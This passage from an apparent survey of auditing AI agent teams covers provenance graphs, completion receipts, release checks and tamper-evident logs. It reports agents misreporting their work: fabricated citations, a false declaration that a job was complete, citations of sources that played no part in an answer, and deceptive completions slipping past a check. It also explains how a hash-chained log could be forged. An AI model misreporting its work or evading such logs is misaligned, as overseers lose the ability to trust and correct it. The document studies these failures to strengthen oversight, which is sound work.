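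A log can even record a setting as confirmed when it has had no effect. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, describe three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in which one scientist directed a team of agents. The agents moved a sample through an X-ray beam, analysed the measurements and chose where to measure next. In the third experiment, the minimum distance between measurements was supposed to be 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed this value. The scientist then saw on a plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent found and corrected the fault in the code.

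The lead agent correctly confirmed the configured setting. A reviewer who traced the claim "the minimum step is 0.01 mm" to its source would have found that number in the configuration. Only the measured positions showed what the instrument had done. A simple program could have compared them with the setting, but nobody thought to write one.

### Who noticed the errors

The X-ray team kept every message, so Luthra and colleagues could use AI models to trace who introduced and caught each error. The lead agent introduced 45–61% of the errors and caught 41–48%, including many of its own. The scientist caught someone else's error in 8–18% of the corrections, often by judging whether a plot made physical sense. The agents also caught some of the scientist's mistakes, such as a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

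In the second experiment, the lead agent had a smaller context window, and the software compacted its conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other two experiments. In 42% of the corrections, specialist agents caught others' errors, and many of these concerned the lead's statements about the specialists' own programs. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the compaction may be responsible. This would fit the experiments on summaries of summaries, but one session that differed from the others in several ways can't establish the cause.

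A small Japanese calligraphy business found that people played a much larger role. Its two human members work with about a dozen specialised agents, which handle jobs such as website engineering, customer relations and research. In *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), the business reports that AI readers went through about 4,000 recorded conversations from February to July 2026 and found roughly 1,900 failures that had been caught. Catching 57–63% of them required a person. These figures are not comparable with the X-ray figures, which include agents' corrections of their own statements and many corrections that required only a clarification.

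The business looked more closely at 19 cases in which agents had redone work that was already settled. A person caught 14, automatic checks caught five, and written instructions to look for earlier work caught none. After publication, the business added a correction explaining that it had found these cases by searching for messages in which the person corrected an agent. When a written instruction works, the agent avoids the mistake and nobody sends such a message, so the case isn't counted. The zero is therefore weak evidence of how well written instructions work.

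In one of the reported failures, the agents' web tool summarized PDFs from their titles when it could not read the body. Written warnings failed three times, and the problem stopped only when the business blocked the tool from opening PDFs. An agent that received such a summary could have cited a real document for claims the tool had invented.

The business admits that its counts are weak. Only 44% of the AI readers' labels were fully sound when judged against the evidence they quoted. The same instruction was 30–50% more or less sensitive when run again weeks later. About 22% of the conversations not selected for signs of a correction contained at least one caught failure, but that figure depends on the same AI readers.

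### A government report with invented references

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the system that automates penalties for people who receive welfare payments. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the academic works the report cited did not exist. One was a book he had never heard of, attributed to his colleague. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

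In October, Deloitte supplied a corrected version that disclosed the use of a "tool chain" based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. The case shows that false references can get past both a large firm's review and a client's, but it is not evidence about handoffs between agents, because the disclosure does not describe a team of agents.

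The errors were exposed with the help of a reader who knew the field well enough to recognise that a cited book could not be real. It also helped that the report was public, whereas many consulting reports go only to the client. An invented book can be caught by searching a library catalogue, but a real book cited for something it does not say would have been much harder to notice. The citation audits suggest that this second fault is more common.

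### Why these cases give no base rate

A list of incidents can't provide a base rate, meaning the share of ordinary agent reports that contain a hidden break. The list includes only the breaks someone found, and the better a break is hidden, the less likely anyone is to find it. A team that has found 19 breaks would have missed one if it finds 95% of them, or 171 if it finds 10%.

The cases are also self-selected, so they could make the problem look either larger or smaller than it is. A university or software company that has built a safeguard has a reason to describe the failures that led to it, and a firm whose agents rarely fail has little to write about. But a business that studies its own mistakes may be unusually careful, and a firm that lost a client over a false figure has good reason to keep quiet.

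Citation audits and Yang and colleagues' study of coding agents' work reports avoid part of this difficulty because they examine a defined set of answers, whether or not anyone has complained. But the citation audits mostly use benchmark questions, and they can't detect records that a tool left out without warning. A report could cite a genuine database response for a count of 600 invoices and pass every citation audit, even if the tool had omitted some invoices.

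A better estimate would start with a random sample of real reports. Reviewers would trace each important claim back to the record and check the record against an independent source. If two reviewers work separately, the overlap in their findings can be used to estimate how many breaks both missed. Suppose one finds 30 breaks and the other 20, with 12 in common. The second reviewer has found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If the second reviewer finds 40% of all breaks, there are about 20 / 0.4 = 50 in total. Together the reviewers have found 38, so about 12 remain. This assumes that a break one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Two copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same breaks, which would make the estimate too low.

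## Recording which evidence supports which claim

A reviewer who wants to check one figure in a report may have to search through thousands of stored messages and tool outputs. A chronological log contains them all but seldom shows how they connect. Neighbouring entries may be unrelated, and the figure may come from a response 40 steps earlier. Researchers therefore store the connections as a graph. Its nodes are the documents, messages and steps of the work, and its edges are the relations between them.

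### The PROV standard and its extension to AI agents

The usual starting point is *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. It has three basic types of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a data set or a web page. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. In the invoice example, the database's response is an entity, the analyst's count is an activity, and the analyst agent and the human manager are both agents.

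Edges record, among other things, that an activity used or generated an entity, that one entity derives from another, or that one agent acted on behalf of another. W3C warns that an activity can use one entity and generate another without the second deriving from the first. If a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas, the painting session used that paint and produced the picture, but the picture does not derive from the paint. Similarly, a language model may receive ten documents and write a sentence from only one of them. PROV leaves the record keeper to decide when one entity derives from another, and it has no relation for evidence that supports a claim.

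*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard to prompts and model decisions. It treats an AI agent as a special kind of PROV agent and each tool execution as an activity. Each call to a language model is a separate activity, which uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response. The software stores all this while the work runs. A developer adds one line above a tool's code to capture its inputs and outputs, and a wrapper around the language model captures prompts and responses.

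The paper's example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts how different settings would affect the next one, and an agent prompts GPT-4o to choose among those settings. Each decision feeds into the next, so one error can spread through thousands of layers. An engineer who notices a strange decision can use the graph to find the prompt and response behind it, then trace it back to the sensor data and forward to every later decision it affected.

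Souza and colleagues demonstrated five such queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live link between sensors and simulation was still under development. They did not measure how often the queries lead an engineer to the true cause. The graph connects a decision to the scores the agent received, but it does not include a judgement on whether those scores justified the decision, which is what an auditor cares about most.

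### Nine relations

In a 2026 survey of 71 works, Wang and colleagues propose a vocabulary that includes such judgements. They call the full graph of an agent's run its execution provenance and define it as G = (V, E, τ, λ, α), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of edges. τ gives each node a type, λ gives each edge one of nine relations, and α adds attributes such as times, contents and sources.

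Apart from the people and programs that act, every node is either an evidence unit or an execution unit. An evidence unit, such as a document, a tool output or a claim, has content that someone can compare with other content. An execution unit is a step that a person or program carried out at a particular time. A log entry that contains both a database call and its result therefore becomes two nodes.

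| Relation | What the edge records | Invoice example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The software gave an item to a step | The count used the retrieval agent's note | Read the log |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The database call generated the response | Read the log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | A corrected report replaces the first | Read the log or match the versions |
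| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The manager's question triggered the database call | Rerun without it, unless the software starts the step automatically |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without an item or an earlier step | The writing step depended on the analyst's figure | Rerun with a change, or track the flow of data |
| Derive | One item's content comes from another's | The "2%" derives from the 600 records | Compare the contents or take the agent's word |
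| Support | One item gives good reason to accept a claim or take a step | The credit policy supports "approval requires a rate below 3%" | Judge the two contents |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | A count of 1,000 invoices contradicts a list of 600 labelled "the invoices" | Judge the two contents |
| Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority makes an item unusable | A complete list invalidates the "2%" | Judge contents, authority and time |

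Use, Generate and Derive keep their PROV meanings. Trigger, Depend-on, Update and Invalidate are stricter versions of PROV relations, and only Support and Contradict are new.

Each edge also has an origin, which indicates how far to trust it. An instrumented edge comes directly from the software that runs the agent. An inferred edge is a later judgement by a person or a model. A declared edge is the agent's own assertion, such as a citation. Wang and colleagues consider declared edges the weakest.

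More detailed logging cannot establish a Support edge or a Depend-on edge. A Support edge requires a judgement that one text justifies another, which no log contains. The survey therefore advises developers with a limited budget to log each step and spend the rest on the ability to rerun steps and on rules for judging support. Those rules must set in advance how strong the evidence has to be, because otherwise two careful reviewers can read the same texts and draw different graphs.

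### Why influence is not support

Suppose the team in the invoice case also finds a news article about the customer's new headquarters. The writing agent recommends approval with the article in its context, but recommends another check when a tester reruns the step without it. The article influenced the recommendation, but it contains nothing about unpaid invoices. The graph should therefore have a Use edge and a Depend-on edge from the writing step to the article, but no Support edge. A reviewer who treated every input as evidence would count the article in favour of approval.

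A source can also support a claim without having influenced it. A complete ledger supports or contradicts the report even if no agent ever opened it, because support depends only on the contents of the ledger and the report. And a claim can come from a source that does not support it. If an agent misreads a table, a citation to the table correctly identifies where the agent's sentence came from, but the sentence is still wrong.

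When someone discovers that an agent acted on a false item in its memory, the survey's method keeps the item and adds edges that mark it as contradicted and the claims based on it as invalid. Deleting the item would remove the explanation of why the agent acted as it did.

Wang and colleagues separate the two questions by defining evidence tracing as a projection of the full graph, meaning a simpler graph computed from it by fixed rules. The projection keeps the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive edges and drops the other five relations. It then adds "support candidates", which are edges marking pairs that nobody has judged yet. A candidate runs from an item to a claim if content could have flowed from the item to the claim through at least one step and no Support or Invalidate edge already connects them. In the survey's worked example of 20 edges, the projection keeps seven, drops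 13 and adds four candidates.

An auditor can't reconstruct a run from its projection, because two runs that use different tools to reach the same claims from the same evidence can have identical projections. The projection is enough to check whether a claim is justified, but finding out why an agent approved the credit requires the full graph.

### The invoice case as a graph

Leaving out the manager's question and the credit policy, the invoice case has nine nodes:

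1. The database call, a step, with the attribute "1,000 invoices requested".
2. The database's response, which the call generated. It contains 600 records and the truncation flag.
3. The retrieval agent's writing step, which used the response.
4. The retrieval agent's note, which step 3 generated. It derives from the response and contains 600 records labelled "the invoices".
5. The analyst's count, a step that used the note.
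6. The claim "12 are overdue, or 2%", which the count generated. It derives from the note, and the note supports it.
7. The writing agent's step, which used the analyst's claim.
8. The claim "The overdue rate is 2%, below the 3% limit", which step 7 generated. It derives from the analyst's claim, and that claim supports it.
9. The manager's approval, a step that used the report. The report supports it.

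All three Support edges are correct. The test for Support takes the source's content as given, and if the note listed all the invoices, a rate of 2% would follow. But Support does not carry over from one edge to the next. The note supports the analyst's claim, which supports the report, but 600 records with a flag showing that more exist do not establish the rate for all 1,000. The database's response therefore does not support the report, which is why there is no edge from node 2 to node 8.

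The projection draws attention to that gap. It drops the eight Use and Generate edges from the list of 14 and keeps the other six. It then adds three candidate edges, one from the response to each of the two claims and one from the note to the report. To judge the candidate between the response and the report, a reviewer has to open the response, which contains the flag.

A program could find the break without judging whether the evidence supports the claim. Node 2 has an attribute for "more records exist" and node 4 does not, although the step between them received no further records. Developers could have each step copy an "incomplete" label from any item it uses to every item it generates, until a later step fetches the missing records. This requires only the edges that the software records automatically. It would raise false alarms, because some claims, such as "at least 12 invoices are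 overdue", remain true however many records are missing.

If the database had sent no flag, a program could still compare the 1,000 invoices requested with the 600 returned. But if the agent had asked for "all invoices", nothing in the graph would expose the truncation. Someone would have to add an independent count as a tenth node, and that count would contradict the note. Many of the silent failures in Singh and colleagues' audit of scientific tools are of this kind. Even when a database sends a flag, the graph won't contain it if the tool's code discards it before returning, because software like PROV-AGENT's stores what that code returns.

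### Four measures of auditability

Even a large graph can leave the important claims without evidence. Rasheed and colleagues propose the Auditable Autonomous Research standard, which includes four measures to detect this. Its basic requirement is that independent reviewers can check a report using only the report, its graph and the cited sources, with far less effort than it took to produce the report.

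| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to their sources ÷ all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source entails the claim ÷ all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports ÷ all such conflicts |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, over a sample of claims |

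For soundness, a person or a model gives each pair of a claim and a cited source a score v between 0 and 1 for how strongly the source entails the claim. The citation counts as valid if v exceeds a threshold τ, which each field sets for itself:

PSnd = (number of citations with v > τ) / (number of citations)

Suppose the report on the invoices makes five claims, with these invented scores and a threshold of 0.5:

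| Claim | Complete path? | Score of each citation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 12 invoices are overdue | Yes | 0.95 |
| The overdue rate is 2% | Yes | 0.20 |
| The policy permits approval below 3% | Yes | 0.97 and 0.90 |
| The customer paid every 2024 invoice on time | Yes | 0.10 |
| Similar customers have a rate of 4% | No | No citation |

Four of the five claims have a complete path, so coverage is 4/5 = 0.8. Three of the five citations score above 0.5, so soundness is 3/5 = 0.6. Coverage alone would overstate how well the evidence supports the claims, because the claim about 2024 leads back to a real ledger that doesn't contain payment dates.

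Neither number gives the share of claims with at least one valid source, which is only two in five. Because soundness counts citations and not claims, a writing agent could also raise it without strengthening the claim that decides the case. Five more good citations for the credit policy, for example, would lift it to 8/10 = 0.8. A reviewer would do better to look at the scores for the claims that matter than at the average.

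The score of 0.20 for the overdue rate depends on what the graph stores as the source. In the standard, a source node has an identifier, an address, an excerpt and a time. If the excerpt contained the 600 records but left out the flag, the same omission that misled the manager, the citation might score 0.9, and soundness would rise to 0.8.

Measuring contradiction transparency requires someone to first find all the conflicts, including those the system missed. Measuring audit effort requires timing real experts. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as a quick substitute, but one 300-page contract can take longer to check than ten short tables. They illustrate the standard with an example question and don't report scores for working research agents.

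### Recording links during the work or rebuilding them later

PROV-AGENT records links as the agents work, so developers must adapt their software beforehand. Many organisations have only ordinary logs. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that rebuilds the graph from such logs.

The program starts with exact matches. If a response contains a filename, web address or other identifier that also appears in a later tool call, the program draws an edge between the two. It then looks for weaker signs of a connection, such as shared values, search terms or column names, and stores these as candidates. Finally, a language model proposes corrections. The program accepts a correction only if it refers to existing nodes, is consistent with the order of events and fits the graph's format. Exact edges, candidates and the model's edits stay distinguishable, so a reviewer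 can decide which to trust.

In one demonstration, an agent calculated a property of a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The log listed the tool calls in order. The rebuilt graph showed several physical constants feeding into one intermediate value, which fed into two energy calculations and then into the final answer. For a first test of accuracy, Wu and colleagues have annotated ten runs by hand, marking 234 correct edges. They call the early results promising, but the full evaluation is still under way.

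How well this would work on the invoice case depends on how the agents exchanged data. If the analyst agent opened a file that the retrieval agent had saved, the filename would give an exact match. If the retrieval agent pasted the records into a message, the program might have to look for shared values, and a number like 600 can appear in many places for unrelated reasons.

In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) combine the two approaches. Their system runs beside an unmodified coding agent, copies the transcript as it grows and sorts it into records by fixed rules. If a row is missing or has an unfamiliar form, the system notes the gap. A separate model then groups the records and adds edges such as "supports" and "checked by". Kim and colleagues stress that the records do not depend on these groups and edges, which are an interpretation. Their display therefore also shows how the model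 built the graph, which helps a reviewer tell a mistake by the agent from a mistake in the tracing.

Recording during the work can preserve material that an ordinary log omits, such as the exact prompt or the text before compaction. It can still miss things, so LEDGER also keeps the full transcript in case the signals it receives from the coding agent don't cover every tool. Rebuilding the record afterward works on finished runs, but it cannot restore a response that nobody saved. With either method, someone still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

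### Summaries that keep pointers to the record

Agents will keep using summaries because their context windows are limited. Reviewers need to know whether a summary replaces the record or points back to it. Ordinary compaction replaces the record, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that each later compaction can only discard more information.

*APG* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps agents repair software by letting them query a database of a program's structure, such as which function calls which. The tool condenses each result into a local summary and combines these into a global one, so the agent doesn't need all the raw results in its context. It also stores the queries, results and error messages, and links them to the operations that produced them. A user who doubts a conclusion can therefore look up the agent's queries and their results.

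Attaching the query to a claim is especially useful when the query returns nothing. Zhong and colleagues point out that an empty result establishes only that the query found nothing within its scope. The relationship may not exist, the database may be incomplete, or the agent may have asked the wrong question. A summary that reads "no such calls" doesn't show which of these explanations applies. A reviewer who has the query can see what the agent searched for, such as the overly long phrase that made the search for clinical trials come back empty.

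On 812 software defects from two collections, agents with APG repaired 32.8% of the defects in one collection and 29.2% in the other at the first attempt, compared with 15.2% and 11.2% for agents given a ready-made selection of the same kind of structural information. APG also cut the input from 45,800 tokens per defect to 4,200. An agent can therefore work well from short summaries while the full results stay outside its context. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the links, because APG's agents also chose their own queries, and the experiment measured repairs rather than reviews.

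Other designs follow the same principle. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes agents that receive short summaries with identifiers for the full logs. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), an agent can recover details from before a compaction through a channel to its own history. A pointer helps only if someone has a reason to follow it. Even if the retrieval agent's note had included a link to the database's response, the analyst agent would have needed to suspect that the list was incomplete, or have instructions to check, before following it. The link would be more useful to a later auditor, whose task is to check.

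### What these records cost

The edges take up little space, but the documents and tool outputs behind them can take up a lot. PROV-AGENT limits this by storing pointers to large data files kept elsewhere, which works only as long as those files still exist.

Judging which items support which claims can take more work than storing the items. A report with 100 claims and 200 stored items has 20,000 possible pairs. The survey's candidates reduce this number by leaving out items whose content could not have reached a claim, but this helps less in a long run, where most early items could have reached most later claims. Testing whether items influenced claims requires one rerun for each suspected dependency.

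Rasheed and colleagues reply that checking a report by hand afterwards can take more effort than writing it, while automated checks of a graph take milliseconds per claim. Their reply is fair for missing sources and broken paths, but a fast check helps less when a complete graph rests on an incomplete source, such as a database that returns a partial list without marking it as partial.

Records also create a privacy risk because they can contain customer data, confidential documents, passwords and whatever an agent has stored in long-term memory. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers collect less, restrict access, encrypt what they keep and set dates for deleting it. Each of these measures can take evidence away from an auditor. If a company deletes the invoices after a year, an auditor can no longer follow the link from the "2%" to its evidence. Auditors can use signatures and hashes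 to detect later changes to a record, but not to confirm that a Support edge was correct in the first place.

The hardest cost to avoid is that the model that writes a claim often writes the link to its evidence as well. The survey keeps these assertions separate from checked support. A source is "cited" for a claim if the agent declared a Support edge, and "supported" applies only if an annotator or a judge inferred one. Two kinds of fault follow directly:

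citation error = cited and not supported

attribution gap = supported and not cited

A graph that merges the two edges into one cannot show either fault. An agent could then fill it with confident links and appear well documented. An agent's stated reasons may also mislead. It may cite a passage that played no part in its answer, or leave out a stored memory that shaped what it did.

A reviewer can partly check an agent's citations against the software's log, without relying on what the model reports. A citation is suspect if no step in the log used the cited document. If a step did use it, the agent at least had the document, and a person or a different model can judge whether it supports the claim.

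### No benchmark tests the whole chain

Wang and colleagues also catalogued what existing tests measure. None of the 25 entries tests the complete chain from evidence and tool outputs through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer, the agent's actions and the repair of errors. Each group of tests covers part of it. Citation benchmarks have correct answers for Support, security benchmarks for whether untrusted data influenced an action, and some debugging benchmarks for which step caused a failure. Wang and colleagues defined full coverage as having correct answers for at least three of the nine relations, and found no benchmark that met this condition. They also found none that scores whether a system can use its records to repair a mistake.

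The survey collected its works by following citations from 15 starting points, and its authors rated them without an independent second rater, so a suitable benchmark may exist outside the catalogue. But there are also practical reasons for the gap. Two experts can draw different but defensible graphs of the same run, for instance when they disagree on whether an unnecessary document counts as a dependency. A test that accepts only one graph would partly measure agreement with the expert who drew it.

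Testing whether a record is complete is even harder, because the missing part is not in the record. The survey suggests setting up test runs in which separate reference software stores everything that happens. In the invoice case, a tester would keep the full list of 1,000 invoices, let the agents work with a database that returns only 600, and check whether their graph contains any sign of the other 400.

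## Receipts, release checks and tamper-evident logs

A provenance graph can show that a claim lacks evidence, but it doesn't stop an agent from reporting the claim. Developers can add software that keeps a task open, or holds back a verdict, until the necessary evidence exists. They can also store the record in a form that exposes later changes.

### Completion receipts

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes MATRIX, a system in which an agent cannot close a task just by saying it has finished. Each task has a definition of done, which lists the evidence the work must produce. The agent submits a receipt with its claim and evidence, and a program compares the evidence with the definition. If something is missing, the task stays open and the program reports what is missing. The failed receipt stays in the log, and each new attempt adds a new one. After a fixed number of failures,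 the program escalates the case instead of accepting the agent's last claim.

Salas tested this on an invented case with six tasks, the approval of a new supplier. The evidence for one task, a data processing agreement, was inadequate. The agent had reviewed its own plan, but without receipts it declared the whole job complete in all three runs. MATRIX kept the task open in all three. In a second version that allowed a retry, MATRIX closed the task only after valid evidence arrived. Three runs of one case can show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would help in practice.

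MATRIX also links each task to the versions of the rules and facts it relied on. When a rule or fact changes, the software follows these links and marks every dependent task, receipt and verdict as out of date. In one test, a privacy rule changed after the agent had completed all six tasks. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated only the affected task each time (3 in total), while a comparison system without such links repeated all six (18 in total). Both ended with up-to-date results, so the links saved work but did not improve accuracy. The links worked only because someone had declared them correctly and told the system about the change.

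If someone later retrieved the 400 missing invoices, these links would mark the analyst's count, the report and the manager's approval as out of date. Whether a receipt would have caught the gap earlier depends on the definition of done. The 600 invoices would have passed if the definition was "the database responded without an error", but not if it was "the number of invoices received equals an independent count".

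Good definitions are hard to write. One of Salas's rules required certain types of policy document before the agent could decide a case. On cases Salas had written, the rule forced an escalation in all 12 runs with a missing document and blocked none of the 120 complete ones. Salas then tried it on 30 sets of documents that AI agents had assembled and reviewed separately. It caught all 23 incomplete sets but also blocked all 7 complete ones. After a revision, it still blocked 17 of 20 complete sets in a larger collection. People who get that many false alarms are likely to start overriding the check.

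The checking code can also have faults. In a later test of a separate part of the software, a revised answer from the model bypassed the final check, and the program accepted two of three deceptive completions. Salas has since fixed this fault.

Salas reports overhead only as the number of model calls. In an experiment on choosing the right policy, an ordinary search system and MATRIX both chose the correct action in all 15 runs, but in 6 of them the ordinary system cited policies that did not apply. When MATRIX checked only the cases the model had flagged, it made no such citations and used 36 calls instead of 30. When it checked every case, it used 41 calls and cited an irrelevant policy twice.

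### Code that decides when an agent may answer

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, apply a similar idea to questions about software. In their system, Agint, the agent fills in a form called a certificate by proposing one record at a time. Code outside the model then applies two rules:

- **STEP:** The code checks a proposed record, grades its evidence and adds it to the certificate. Nobody can change or remove a record after that.
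- **CLOSE:** When the agent proposes a verdict, the code releases it only if the certificate contains the evidence that this verdict requires and no settled result contradicts it.

The certificate is a set E, and admitting a record a replaces E with E ∪ {a}. CLOSE uses only the contents of the set, so an outsider can repeat the decision without running the model again. He and colleagues shuffled the records of saved certificates into 25 random orders, and the decision was the same every time.

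The code, not the agent, assigns the grades. A field is "open" when it is empty, "filled" when it contains only the agent's prose, and "cited" when it points to a line of code that exists. It becomes "witnessed" only when the surrounding software has run a program and observed the fault itself; the agent's statement that it reproduced a crash is not enough. Like a working link in a research report, a cited line may exist without supporting the claim.

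In the main test, agents had to predict whether a proposed change to a program, called a patch, would pass its tests, without running any code. He and colleagues scored how well the agents identified bad patches. The score combines the share of bad patches rejected with the share of rejections that were right, and 1 is perfect:

| Model | SWE-bench-Live, plain agent | SWE-bench-Live, Agint | DeepSWE, plain agent | DeepSWE, Agint |
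|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.598 | 0.654 | 0.537 | 0.619 |
| GLM-5 | 0.256 | 0.543 | 0.104 | 0.173 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.171 | 0.494 | 0.019 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.032 | 0.496 | 0.000 | 0.467 |

The weaker models gained most on SWE-bench-Live, but these scores make the improvement look larger than it was. GLM-5's overall accuracy there rose only from 55% to 63%. On the harder DeepSWE patches, its accuracy rose from 48.5% to 50.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Much of Qwen's gain came from reaching a verdict more often, since the plain agent seldom reached one and each missing verdict counted as an error. The plain agents also ran only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

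Agint is more convincing when the software can test a claim by running code. In another experiment, where agents investigated warnings about possible bugs, Agint reproduced 293 of 475 suspected null dereferences, in which a program tries to use an object that does not exist. An agent with an ordinary command line reproduced 253. For another type of bug the two were almost level, at 62 and 58 of 117. Despite its stricter procedure, Agint was cheaper here, at $3.66 per warning compared with $8.83 for the ordinary agent. On the patches, full Agint runs cost more than the plain agent's.

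He and colleagues also tested Agint on 142 known bugs and the repaired versions of the same programs. It confirmed every bug and none in the repaired versions, although the agent had submitted supposed proof of bugs in 138 of them. Two fake crash reports that the researchers wrote by hand would have passed the crash test, so the check can be fooled, but no agent produced such a fake.

### Numbers that must come from a tool

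*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural engineering system that requires a recorded analysis or check for every numerical claim in a report. If the calculation software is unavailable, the agent must stop and say so. Across nine models, the full system completed 82.9% of standard tasks, compared with 22.0% for a version with only general guidance. This comparison does not measure the effect of the rule about numbers, because the two versions differed in several other ways and only four of the benchmark's tasks required a report.

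DREAMS, developed at the University of Michigan, is adding a stricter version of this rule in response to the fabrications described earlier. Each tool result receives a unique reference, which only a tool call can create, and every number in a report must carry one. For settings that a person has marked as sensitive, a program checks that the cited result exists and that the value matches. A supervising agent also specifies in advance which results the report must contain, so the writer cannot leave out an inconvenient one unnoticed.

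A matching number can still come from the wrong calculation, so an AI judge then checks whether the number's source makes sense. The developers tested five models as judges on 145 cases, 83 containing a fake and 62 legitimate. Claude Fable 5 approved 3 fakes and flagged 1 legitimate case, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 1 fake but flagged 10 legitimate cases. The developers also used these cases to tune the judge's instructions, so the judge may do worse on new cases. In one run, the judge used about 10% of all tokens.

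The invoice report would still pass these checks, because its 2% comes from a genuine tool result. The supervising agent could have prevented the error by requiring the report to include the total number of invoices.

### Hash-chained logs

Receipts and release checks are only as trustworthy as the log that stores them. A hash is a short code computed from a text or file, and it changes when the contents change. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it.

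Real systems use hashes such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same code. The toy version here is far too weak for real use, but a reader can check it by hand. Each entry's code is the remainder after multiplying the previous entry's code by 37, adding the number in the new entry, and dividing by 997. The first entry uses 0 as the previous code.

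| Entry | Content | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoices requested: 1,000 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | Invoices received: 600 | 3 | 711 |
| 3 | Invoices overdue: 12 | 711 | 397 |

Suppose someone later changes the 600 in entry 2 to 1,000. Its code becomes 114, the remainder when 37 × 3 + 1,000 = 1,111 is divided by 997. Entry 3 still gives the previous code as 711, so the change is visible. A careful forger would also rewrite entry 3, changing the previous code to 114 and entry 3's own code to 242. The log would then be consistent again, and only someone who had kept the original final code, 397, elsewhere could detect the forgery.

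In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested such a log, with 10,000 entries, by editing or deleting entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed the change at nine of them. It missed the change to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. They closed this gap by sealing the entries in groups of 100. The software combines each group's hashes in pairs, then does the same with the results until one hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, also lets an auditor check one entry with about seven hashes instead of all 100.

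An operator could still keep two complete logs and show a different one to each auditor. To prevent this, the system publishes a code for each group on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The published code R also covers the previous group:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

Here H is the hash function, M_t is the current group's code, and ‖ joins the two codes. A missing group therefore leaves a visible gap. With these published codes, the system detected the second log in all ten tests.

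The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 for ordinary logging, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing codes for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Larger groups of entries cost less to publish but leave more time for tampering. At one entry per second, an attacker who takes over the computer can rewrite up to about 100 seconds of unpublished entries. The chain will also preserve any false entries the attacker writes from then on.

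It therefore matters who writes the log. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer. The application records the agent's actions, and the agent has no tool for writing to the log. The application also stores a hash of each file the agent uses or creates. If a figure changes after the agent cites it in its notes, the application marks the citation as stale. However, the agent runs commands with the same permissions as the user, so a command could presumably alter the log file. A copy on another computer would protect against this. The published comparison of K-Dense with two other products did not test the log.

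### What these devices prove

In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), each piece of evidence comes with a statement of what it supports, what it assumes and what it leaves open. The first five rows below apply Brömme's distinctions to the invoice case, and the last two extend the same reasoning to receipts and release checks:

| Device | What it supports | What it leaves open |
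|---|---|---|
| Hash | The stored database response still matches the one the software hashed | Whether the response was true or complete |
| Signature | The retrieval agent's key signed this note | Whether the note is accurate, and whether someone else was using the key |
| Published hash | The note existed by a certain time | Exactly when the agent wrote it |
| Sequence numbers | The order of events according to the log | Whether anything happened outside the log |
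| Recorded approval | Someone recorded the manager's approval under a particular policy | Whether the approval was wise or legally sufficient |
| Accepted receipt | The evidence met the definition of done | Whether the definition asked for the right evidence |
| "Cited" grade in Agint | The source exists | Whether the source supports the claim |

A signature ties a statement to a key and shows that nobody has changed the statement since it was signed. If the retrieval agent signs a note that calls 600 records "the invoices" when another 400 invoices are missing, the signature makes the note harder to deny later, but no more accurate. Signing, chaining and publishing every log entry would not correct the omission.

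Brömme proposes a simple measure of missing events:

C = M / N_expected

M is the number of expected events that the log contains, and N_expected is the number it should contain. Brömme intends the measure for events such as approvals and tool calls, but it works for invoices too. If the log contains 600 of an expected 1,000 invoices, C is 600/1,000 = 0.6. The expected number must come from outside the log, because using the log's own count would give 600/600 = 1, however many invoices are missing.

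Even a value of 1 covers only the events that someone knew to expect. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise state that their recorder does not guarantee that every event reaches it. They suggest hosting the gateway for tool calls on hardware that can prove which code it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but it would not reveal invoices that the database never sent.

### Evidence spread across agents and companies

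*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the term "evidence fragmentation" for cases where no single record contains the whole decision. Each agent has its own context and timestamps, so a reviewer may not be able to tell what one agent knew when another acted. The logs usually show what the agents did, but not why they had permission to do it.

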